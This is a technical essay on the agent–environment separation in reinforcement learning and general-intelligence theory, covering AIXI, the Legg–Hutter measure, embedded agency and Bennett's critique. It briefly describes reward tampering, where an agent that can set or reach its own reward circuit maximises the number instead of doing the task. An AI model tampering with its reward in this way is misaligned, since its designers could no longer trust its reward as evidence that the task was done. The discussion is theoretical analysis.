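# The Separation of Agent and Environment as a Modelling Assumption for General Intelligence

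## The agent–environment loop and what its separation assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can use a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. Its models consist of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else in the model. The environment receives each action and returns what the agent senses. Most mathematical theories of general intelligence start from the same division, including the theory of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments. The division assumes that agent and environment are distinct systems that affect each other only through the signals that pass between them. Authors also call this separation assumption dualistic or Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from body. It fits a chess program well, but it fits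 less well when a machine stands in the room it acts on and runs on a processor that someone can unplug.

### The interaction loop

At each time step, a robot vacuum cleaner's control program issues one action (forward, left, right, or back to the dock). It then receives an observation from its bump sensor, camera and battery gauge, together with a reward, perhaps one point per gram of dust minus a small penalty for energy use. The observation and reward together make up a percept. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. In this model, a very simple policy, such as turning left after every bump, and a complicated one that relies on a floor plan built from months of data are both functions of the history.

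Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on AIXI and related agents, sets this out for the general case. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to a probability distribution over a finite set of actions. An environment $\nu$ maps each history, plus the action that follows it, to a distribution over a finite set of percepts. Write $a_k$ and $e_k$ for the action and percept at step $k$, and $h_k$ for the history after that step. Policy and environment together then fix the probability of every history:

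$$P(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

The product itself assumes very little, because the chain rule of probability lets us factorise any process that alternates actions and percepts in this way. The assumption enters when a theorist holds $\nu$ fixed and changes $\pi$ to ask how another policy would have fared. Reinforcement learning depends on such comparisons, since the optimal policy for $\nu$ is the one with the highest expected total reward in $\nu$. These comparisons make sense only if the environment's response to an action depends on the history and the action, not on any other feature of the policy.

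The names "agent" and "environment" also hide a symmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that in a version of the model without rewards, exchanging the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The form of the two functions therefore doesn't identify either as the intelligent one. They differ because only the agent receives the reward, and because the designer may choose $\pi$ but must take $\nu$ as given.

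Histories grow without limit, and most practical algorithms need something shorter. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state is enough, because the probability $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ depends only on the present state $s$ and action $a$. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For the vacuum, position, charge and a map of the remaining dust might be enough. Its last bump-sensor reading would not be, because a sofa and a wall produce the same bump.

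Their small example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and at low charge it can also go and recharge. A search at low charge leaves the charge low with probability $\beta$ and brings in $r_{\text{search}}$ cans on average. With probability $1-\beta$ the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the next state is "high". The agent in this model is only the component that makes the high-level choice. The robot's battery, arm and navigation software are all part of its environment. Because the model assumes that agent and environment are separate, a flat battery only gives the agent a reward of −3, and the same policy chooses again at the next step. Physics doesn't guarantee this for a real robot, since a flat battery would halt any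 computer that drew on it.

MDPs are a narrow special case for a theory of general intelligence. When the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP. Leike notes that such a model can represent any environment if it has infinitely many states, since each history can be a state. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of the environments in over 2,000 publications, Luo, Luo and colleagues regard the MDP as a convenience, because many current environments with language, memory or tool use violate the Markov condition. Dropping that condition changes what the next percept may depend on, but the model still has the same two functions with two channels between them.

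### Control as the criterion for the boundary

If the environment is "everything else", the modeller needs a rule for where the agent stops. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This rule puts the boundary well inside the robot vacuum's casing. The wheels and motors belong to the environment because wheels slip and motors stall, so a command to move does not guarantee motion. The sensing hardware belongs to the environment too. Sutton and Barto also place the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or animal in the environment.

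The boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it, and the floor is part of a robot vacuum's environment even if the vacuum has a perfect floor plan.

This matters most for the reward. The circuit that weighs the dust and converts grams into points is inside the vacuum, along with the processor that runs the policy. Sutton and Barto still count it as part of the environment because the reward defines the task, so the agent may know the full reward formula but must not be able to change the reward at will. If one of its actions were to set the reward to its maximum, the policy with the highest expected reward would choose that action at every step, whether or not the floor was clean, and the reward would no longer specify a cleaning task.

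Luo and colleagues instead separate the reward function from the environment's dynamics and assign it to a "task", so that one maze can host several tasks. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) raises a more basic objection, that an environment does not give rewards and some of its states are merely more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals. Sutton and Barto have an answer, since they already grant that natural learners presumably compute their rewards inside their bodies. Their answer keeps the formalism consistent, but "environment" then covers part of an animal's own brain, which departs somewhat from the word's ordinary meaning.

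The "has to" in the argument about reward is also best read as a stipulation of what must hold for the reward to define a task. A given machine may not meet this condition. For example, a robot with an arm and a screwdriver might well be able to reach its reward circuit.

### The assumptions inside the separation

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the agent of the standard models to a person playing a video game from outside, and contrasts it with an embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the separation of agent from environment the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning. This separation consists of several assumptions, and a system can satisfy some of them while violating others.

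1. The input and output channels are fixed. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines the interface between agent and environment as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, which stay the same throughout. If this fails, the sets change during the run, as when the vacuum acquires a network connection, and a policy defined on the old histories assigns no action to the new ones.
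2. Something outside the environment computes the policy. The definition of an agent in the same paper deliberately ignores every mechanism that might produce its behaviour. If this fails, the processor is one more object in the room, and facts about what the policy will choose are facts about the room.
3. The environment cannot rewrite the policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist in just this sense: its actions adapt to its percepts, but no event overwrites the rule by which they adapt. If this fails, spilled water or a firmware update can put a different policy in charge of all the remaining steps.
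4. The agent influences the environment only through its actions. If this fails, the environment responds to something else about the agent: the heat of its processor, say, or its source code, which another program can read and react to before the agent has done anything.
5. Agent and environment share no limit on computing resources. If this fails, deliberation uses up the charge that the brushes need, and the agent may be too small to hold an exact model of the world that contains it.
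6. The reward arrives from outside. If this fails, the system can set or distort the number itself, and a high reward stops being evidence of a clean floor.

On the physical side of these failures, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on them, manipulate them and damage them. The fifth assumption has also been studied formally. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the learner as an automaton whose inputs, outputs and internal state are all parts of the environment's state, and derives from this that the automaton cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs. The standard loop has no such limit, because $\pi$ may be any function of the history.

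How much these assumptions matter depends on the application. Leike judges the dualistic model accurate for an algorithm that plays chess, Go or video games, and thinks this explains why the model is so common in AI research. No legal chess move, for example, can damage the computer that runs the program. But the model is imperfect even for games, because in a game with a clock, searching for a move uses up playing time, which violates the fifth assumption. Leike says the dualistic assumption is often untrue for agents in the real world, because the environment computes them.

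Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment fixes some of these failures. If a wheel slips, the modeller can move it outside the agent and treat the slipping as part of the environment's dynamics. The same works for a drifting camera. It does not work for the computation of the policy, because wherever the modeller draws the boundary, some physical device has to carry out the policy, and that device obeys the same physical laws as the environment.

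### Location and necessity

It is easy to confuse two questions about the boundary between agent and environment: whether its location is arbitrary, and whether a theory of intelligence needs a boundary at all.

Sutton and Barto leave much of the decision about where to draw the agent–environment boundary to the modeller. One of their exercises considers driving a car, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. Their text gives only the practical answer that selecting the states, actions and rewards of a task settles the boundary for that task. They add that several agents can run at once in a complicated robot, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the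 state that a lower-level agent faces. The same component can therefore be the agent in one description and part of the environment in another. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes a similar problem in software, where it is not always clear which lines are the agent when a program is a single series of instructions.

Although the analyst is free to choose the boundary, the choice can have consequences. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the optimal value function, which gives the best expected total reward after each state and action, generally depends on where the boundary is drawn, although many algorithms behave the same wherever the analyst imagines it. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, treats all the other players of a shared game as part of one player's environment. This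 leaves that player's expected reward unchanged while the others keep their policies fixed. Once the others learn, the player's environment drifts from episode to episode, even though the rules of the joint game stay the same. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control over its surroundings grows. This is to be expected under Sutton and Barto's criterion, which places the boundary at the limit of the agent's control.

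The location of the boundary between agent and environment can be arbitrary whether or not a theory needs a boundary. A surveyor can put the origin of a coordinate system anywhere, but needs an origin to write down any coordinates. The geometry of the same points can be described without an origin, using the distances between them. A boundary can also have a natural location without being necessary. The rules of chess fix what counts as a move, which gives a chess program a natural boundary, but a physicist could describe the computer and the board without dividing them into agent and environment.

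The critics differ on how much they would change. *Open Ended Intelligence* lists the clear distinction between agent and environment as the first strong assumption of the agent–environment model. A theory that started without this assumption would have to explain how a distinct agent arises. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to an "environment spotlight", the field's habit of modelling environments more carefully than agents, but they want to keep reinforcement learning as a paradigm for the science of intelligent agents.

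The two questions also require different evidence. To argue that the boundary's location is arbitrary, one can redraw it elsewhere in the same system and check whether anything of interest changes. Arguing that the boundary is dispensable takes more work, because one has to explain choice, learning and reward in a system without it and then recover the results already proved using two-part models.

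## The separation in AIXI and the universal intelligence measure

AIXI maximises expected reward without knowing beforehand which computable environment it will face. It gives every such environment some probability, with more for those that have shorter programs. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used the same weighting to give any policy a numerical score, which they proposed as a definition of machine intelligence. Both constructions assume the separation at several points, most visibly where the formulas treat actions as inputs that need no explanation. Legg and Hutter also claimed that their score was objective, but that claim has held up less well than the mathematics.

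### Program length and the universal prior

It is easiest to begin with a learner that only predicts. After the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter use this example to show that a learner needs something besides the data, and they choose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. To make "simplest" exact they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string $x$:

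$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer chosen for measuring program length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, since hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself.

A hypothesis of complexity $K$ starts with weight $2^{-K}$, so each additional bit of program length halves the weight. This standard universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1.

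Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of prediction on this basis in 1964. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a program of $n$ bits generates the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about $1.4n$ mistakes over the whole infinite sequence. But the probability it gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

The choice of $U$ makes only a limited difference here. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs after reading a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). The bound on mistakes therefore also changes by at most a constant. Leike warns that this constant can be large, which rules out finite-time guarantees that hold on every machine. In the long run, though, the predictor succeeds even on a bad machine, because the next symbol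 arrives whatever the predictor guessed, and these symbols correct the early errors caused by a bad prior.

### Environments as responses to actions

AIXI has to act as well as predict, so its hypotheses must describe how the world responds. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when it receives the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. This is the environment's share of the product that gives the probability of a history:

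$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

Such a function is called a chronological conditional semimeasure. "Chronological" means that a percept cannot depend on later actions. A "semimeasure" is a probability assignment whose total may be less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment stops or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter treat it mainly as a technical device and say that the interpretation makes no difference. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected total reward, so death in this model deprives the agent of future reward but never gives it a different policy.

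AIXI's hypothesis class contains the semimeasures that are lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approximate their probabilities from below ever more closely.

The double bar in $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ is the clearest mark of the separation. An ordinary conditional probability $P(e\mid a)$ is the ratio $P(e,a)/P(a)$, so it requires a probability for the action, whereas $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ does not. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a thesis that calls its setup dualistic, uses the double bar to show that whatever follows it is a parameter. A parameter here is an input with no probability of its own, like $n$ in the formula for the chance of three heads in $n$ coin tosses.

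A hypothesis about the robot vacuum's surroundings must therefore account for every reading of the bump sensor, but it need not account for the robot's turns. Suppose a loose wire inside the casing makes the robot turn left and also makes the camera flicker. No hypothesis of this form can represent the wire as the common cause. It can model the flicker as a response to the left turn or as unrelated noise. Joint AIXI, a variant that predicts actions and percepts together, removes this restriction.

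Majeed shows that the fixed interface allows some flexibility. If the available actions change over time, the modeller can take the union of all the action sets and have the environment ignore any that are currently invalid. A "no action" option covers the steps in which the agent is still deliberating while the environment keeps changing. Both methods work, provided that the modeller can list every action the agent will ever have before the run begins.

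### The mixture and the choice of action

AIXI doesn't know which $\nu$ is true, so it averages over all of them:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

An equivalent, though not exactly equal, construction gives the reference machine random bits as its program and the actions as a separate input, then takes the probability that the machine prints the observed percepts. The machine's layout separates agent from environment, since actions enter through one channel, percepts leave through another, and the program represents only the environment.

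After a history $h$, the weight of each environment becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})/\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. Environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability gain weight, and a deterministic environment that would have produced different percepts gets weight zero. The agent's policy does not appear in this expression, so AIXI learns about the world only from the percepts that follow its actions, not from its own choice of action.

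*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the choice of action in a single expression. With $m$ as the last step that the agent cares about, and $q$ ranging over programs for the environment, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\!\!\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}\!\!2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sums over percepts average over what the environment might do. The maxima select the best action at each later step, given the percepts received by then.

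A small example shows why the order of these operations matters. The robot vacuum is in a room with a door that may lead to a clean room, a dusty room or a staircase. At each step the robot can clean where it is, for a reward of 0.05, or go through the door and clean there. Beyond the door, it earns nothing in the clean room and 0.1 per step in the dusty room. If there is a staircase, the reward is 0 from then on. Suppose these are the only environments considered, and their shortest programs are 2, 2 and 6 bits long. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/64, a ratio of 16 to 16 to 1.

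With one step left, going through the door has an expected reward of $\tfrac{16}{33}\times 0.1\approx 0.048$, slightly less than the 0.05 for staying. With two steps left, staying both times earns 0.10. If the robot goes through the door first, it can base its second choice on the first percept. If it finds the clean room, it returns and earns 0.05 in total. If it finds the dusty room, it stays and earns 0.20. If it finds the stairs, it earns 0. The expected total is $\tfrac{16}{33}(0.05+0.20)\approx 0.121$, so the robot opens the door.

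The separation enters this calculation wherever there is a maximum over a later action. A robot that treated itself as one more machine in the building would have to predict its own action at the second step, allowing for a damaged processor or an overnight software update. AIXI instead takes a maximum, which amounts to assuming that the same rule will still be choosing. The expression also takes each reward $r_k$ directly from the percept, regardless of what produced it.

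The expression also does not account for the computation needed to evaluate it. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell from the output when it had settled. AIXI therefore does not belong to the class of environments over which it averages.

### What the separation makes provable

Under modest conditions, every environment in AIXI's class has an optimal policy. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. Defining "optimal" requires comparing the values of all policies in the same $\nu$, so it relies on the assumption that the environment responds only to the history and the action.

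The mixture $\xi$ belongs to the class as well, so it too has an optimal policy. That policy is AIXI by definition.

A second result is that while AIXI follows its own policy in a computable environment, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. The reason is the same as for Solomonoff's predictor. For any sequence of actions, however they were chosen, the mixture $\xi$ assigns the actual percepts at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that the true environment $\mu$ assigns them, so its predictions of what AIXI observes can't stay badly wrong forever.

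The guarantee covers only the history that AIXI's own policy generates, so AIXI may not learn the value of actions it never takes. The vacuum that always stays in the first room can learn to predict that room perfectly and still be wrong about what is beyond the door.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter condense many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They base their case for the agent–environment loop on this wording. To achieve goals in an environment, an agent must be able to send signals to it and receive signals from it, and must have some way to find out what the goal is. Explaining the goal in language would presuppose too much, since this doesn't work even on dogs, so they add a channel with the simplest possible meaning, a number that indicates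 how good the present situation is. They concede that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

Legg and Hutter regard the agent-environment framework as extremely general, and suggest that with a little imagination one can express seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test in it. Control theory uses the same structure under other names. The framework does not specify how the agent or the environment works internally.

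A test already has someone who takes it and someone who sets it, so tests naturally fit a two-part model. The argument shows that the loop can express a very wide range of tasks for an agent that is already distinct from its surroundings. It doesn't establish that every intelligent system is distinct in this way, which the informal definition assumes by referring to an agent in an environment.

The score itself is

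$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has a very high $V$ in the chess environment. But chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which action has paid best after each observation, repeats that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. A learner that looks back two steps does better still, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better again. AIXI has the highest score of all, which follows almost directly from the definitions, because $\Upsilon$ is expected reward under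 the same weighting that AIXI uses.

The policy $\pi$ can be any function of the history. Legg and Hutter mention an algorithm, an incomputable function, and a person pressing keys. The amount of computation a policy needs doesn't affect its score. They argue that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence would be either superfluous, if nature imposes the limits anyway, or wrong, since a rat with human-level problem-solving would not count as cleverer than a human because its brain is smaller. The rat example is fair, but deliberation uses no resources in any of the environments in $E$, so the score cannot reflect the failure of a policy that plans well but drains its battery while planning. In a later proposal, space-time embedded intelligence, the environment computes the agent.

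Legg and Hutter describe the measure as objective because it depends on no subjective criteria and is in no way anthropocentric. They base this claim on universal computation, which is the same notion whether it is defined by Turing machines or any other known model. They acknowledge, however, that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple.

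### Two machines, opposite rankings

The example of the robot and the door is enough to show the problem. The run lasts ten steps. The cautious policy cleans the first room throughout. The curious policy goes through the door at the first step, returns if the room beyond is clean, and stays there if it is dusty. On machine A, the three environments have programs of 2, 2 and 6 bits, as before. Machine B differs only in that the staircase has a program of 1 bit.

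| Beyond the door | Reward of cautious policy | Reward of curious policy | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dusty room | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Staircase | 0.50 | 0 | 1/64 | 1/2 |

Counting only these environments, the curious policy scores about 0.36 on machine A and the cautious one about 0.26. On machine B the curious policy still scores 0.36, but the cautious one scores 0.50. Both policies behave as before and earn the same reward in each environment, so the cautious policy's score rises only because machine B weights the environments differently.

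A difference of five bits is tiny by the standards of the invariance theorem. For Solomonoff's predictor, it would raise the limit on mistakes by about seven. Here it multiplies the weight of one environment by 32, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The ranking reverses once the staircase's program is no longer than the other two.

Each policy is also the best available on the machine that favours it. An AIXI built on machine A, restricted to these environments, opens the door at once. One built on machine B never opens it, so it never sees anything that would distinguish a staircase from a dusty room, and the probability it assigns to the staircase stays at one half throughout. A predictor's data eventually outweigh its prior, but an agent's data depend on its actions, and its prior can lead it to avoid the actions that would correct that prior.

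### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter prove this in general. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any computable policy $\pi$. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the original mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first deviation, the reward drops to 0 for ever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

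which is again a legitimate universal mixture, because every environment still has some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 99%, and a deviation has an expected value of at most 0.0099. An AIXI with this prior therefore copies $\pi$ for as long as $\pi$ promises more than 0.01.

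The policy $\pi$ can be poor. If the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets every third bit right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of them right, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin. When choosing among slot machines, an AIXI with such a prior can stay forever with any machine that pays something.

Another construction, the indifference prior, applies when the agent cares only about the first $m$ steps. With two actions, coded 0 and 1, the altered reference machine uses the first $m$ bits of a program as a key to flip the agent's actions, then runs the rest of the program on the result. Because the key bits are random, the resulting actions have the same distribution whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal.

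Leike and Hutter conclude that on any given intelligence measure, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum, because a dogmatic prior can make them imitate a bad policy. They also conclude that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another approach is to hold AIXI fixed and change the measure by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while policies that start with a different action score close to 1. The construction uses only the first action, so it works against any deterministic policy.

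Pareto optimality, an older defence of AIXI that does not depend on a particular prior, fails for a different reason. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Whenever two policies differ after some history, the class contains an environment that rewards one choice and punishes the other, so no policy dominates another. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

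### Replies on behalf of the measure

An obvious remedy is to rule out contrived reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. Another option is to require short translation programs in both directions between the candidate machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate these lengths for their own constructions. Running the standard machine's programs on a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes only 7 additional bits. In the other direction, the length they give grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, so the requirement excludes elaborate dogmas more readily than simple ones such as "do nothing", which is a very short program. Someone also still has to choose the standard machine, which raises the original problem of choosing a reference machine again.

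Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice. He looked for a weighting of universal machines that would be stable when each machine simulates the others with a probability set by the length of the translation program, but no such weighting exists.

Legg and Hutter expect simple machines to mostly agree about highly capable agents, but whether they do is still an open question. The dogmatic machines don't refute this expectation, since nobody would pick one by accident. However, no one has defined "natural" in a way that excludes them without appealing to judgement, which an objective measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

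Restricting the environments is more promising than restricting the machine. In an ergodic Markov decision process, where no mistake is irreversible, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value after every history, provided the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. The effect of the prior fades because the agent can always recover and try something else. But some mistakes in the real world are irreversible, and a measure that leaves them out is much less universal.

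One can also change the agent. Leike and Hutter attribute the trouble to a lack of exploration, because an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting its beliefs before it has learned much. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration, and its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. However, BayesExp takes exploratory actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being harmful or dangerous. The criterion is also weaker than it sounds, since it measures the shortfall from the best value still possible, and a robot at the bottom of the stairs satisfies it because no policy could earn any reward from there.

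The remaining option is to accept that the measure is relative to a reference machine. Once a machine $U$ is fixed, $\Upsilon$ is a well-defined function of policies, and "intelligent relative to $U$" has a precise meaning. Every test has to weight its different kinds of question, as Legg and Hutter point out about human intelligence tests. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the hope that universal computation would determine the weights.

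### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) that the dependence on the reference machine results from a deeper mistake. He writes $f_1$ for a piece of software, $f_2$ for whatever interprets it, and $f_3$ for the world in which it succeeds or fails, so the outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. A claim about how well $f_1$ performs is incomplete unless it specifies $f_2$, because the same program does different things on different interpreters. Descartes thought that the pineal gland translated between an immaterial mind and the body. Bennett argues that AI theorists have given a Turing machine the same role, and he calls the resulting picture computational dualism. In his view, software is only a configuration of hardware, so a theory of software minds describes nothing real.

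Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, repeats this criticism and extends it to François Chollet's measure, which treats intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills and also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. He adds that the developer who decides whether the software has done its job is part of $f_3$, so success also depends on something outside the program.

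The argument works against AIXI as a recipe, because "maximise expected reward under a universal prior" does not determine any behaviour until someone chooses a reference machine, and a different machine gives a different policy. The argument is weaker against the intelligence measure than Bennett suggests. $\Upsilon$ scores policies, and a policy is already a complete rule of behaviour, which corresponds in Bennett's notation to $f_2(f_1)$, the software after interpretation. In the example of the door, both policies behaved identically on machines A and B, and only the weights of the environments changed. Bennett calls his use of the three functions informal, but it merges the machine that interprets the agent's software with the reference machine in $\Upsilon$, which only sets the weight of each environment. A defender of the measure can therefore accept everything he says about interpreters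 and still deny that it bears on a policy's score.

Part of the charge survives this reply, because the formalism still contains no term for the physical device that computes the policy.

### Cognition as part of the environment

Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view in philosophy of mind that thinking happens through an organism's activity in its surroundings, not only inside its head. He rearranges the functions as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, so that the interpreter is the laws of nature, the environment runs on them, and the mind is subject to the environment.

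The formal version begins with a set of states and assumes nothing about their contents. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts, which Bennett compares to a window onto the part of the world where the cognition takes place, such as one particular computer. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold together. Its completions are the statements that contain it, and its weakness is the number of its completions.

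For example, a robot vacuum might have a vocabulary of three facts that can hold in any combination: the bumper is pressed, there is a drop ahead, and the robot is turning. A task specifies some inputs and which of their completions are correct outputs. In the first task, the input is "bumper pressed" and the correct outputs are the completions that include "turning". A policy is itself a statement, and it is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs. Both {turning} and {bumper pressed, turning} are correct. The first is weaker because it has four completions and the second has two, and Bennett's rule is to learn the weakest correct policy. If the task is enlarged so that the robot must also turn at a drop, {turning} is still correct but {bumper pressed, turning} is not.

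In this description, the robot's turning is a fact about the world, just like the drop in front of it. The description has no double bar and no separate rule of behaviour. Bennett reports proofs that weakness is the best possible guide to which policies will generalise, given a fixed vocabulary and a uniform distribution over tasks. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour, which he presents as objective.

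The theory also makes assumptions. It takes the set of states as given, and someone chooses the vocabulary, a choice that Bennett himself says is a bottleneck on intelligence. His upper bound addresses this by letting the vocabulary vary too, until it includes every possible fact, but he grants that any system we can build has a finite vocabulary. The theory also stipulates which outputs are correct, and Bennett sets aside the question of where rewards come from. The 2025 paper describes the formalism as moving the interpreter outside the environment and treating it as unknowable. The theory therefore still has an interpreter, but the theorist can't choose a convenient one.

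Bennett also infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have theorised. An upper bound that no finite system can reach isn't enough to support this inference, because it doesn't establish how close to the bound a system must come to be dangerous.

Bennett's uniform distribution over tasks is the assumption in his theory most similar to Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine. He defends it by arguing that any other distribution would mean that the environment favours some goals over others. But the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary. If an engineer describes the bumper with ten facts and the drop sensor with one, there are far more tasks about bumps than about drops, so a uniform distribution gives bumps more total weight. Bennett's theory removes the policy that stands outside the world, but its weighting of tasks still depends on the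 chosen vocabulary, just as Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments depends on the machine used to measure their simplicity. The location of the boundary also remains a choice, since the vocabulary determines which part of the world counts as the place where cognition happens.

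## What changes when the boundary is moved

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang moves the boundary within a single system, a program that plays Atari games, and checks which quantities change. Programmers usually shrink each high-resolution frame of the game before feeding it to the neural network that estimates the value of each move. The shrinking can count as the last stage of the environment, which then outputs small images, or as the first stage of the agent, which then receives large ones.

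The computer runs identically under both descriptions. The network receives the same pixels, the game receives the same moves, and training adjusts the weights by the same amounts. But the optimal value function $Q^*$, which gives the best expected total reward after each state $s$ and action $a$, is different. Suppose that the ball in the game is one pixel wide and that shrinking the image erases it. $Q^*$ depends on where the ball is if the large images are the states, but averages over the places where the ball might be if the small images are. An engineer who wants the network to learn $Q^*$ therefore needs to specify which images are the states.

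### Two contexts and a constant

Jiang's smallest example is a decision problem that lasts one step. The learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward, so $Q^*$ is just the expected reward for each context and action. From a set of recorded contexts, actions and rewards, the learner picks the function with the smallest mean squared error in a fixed class $\mathcal F$, then takes whichever action that function rates highest. Theorists usually assume realizability, which here means that $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^*$. A standard theorem covers the case where it doesn't:

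$$v(\hat\pi)\;\ge\; v^*-2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

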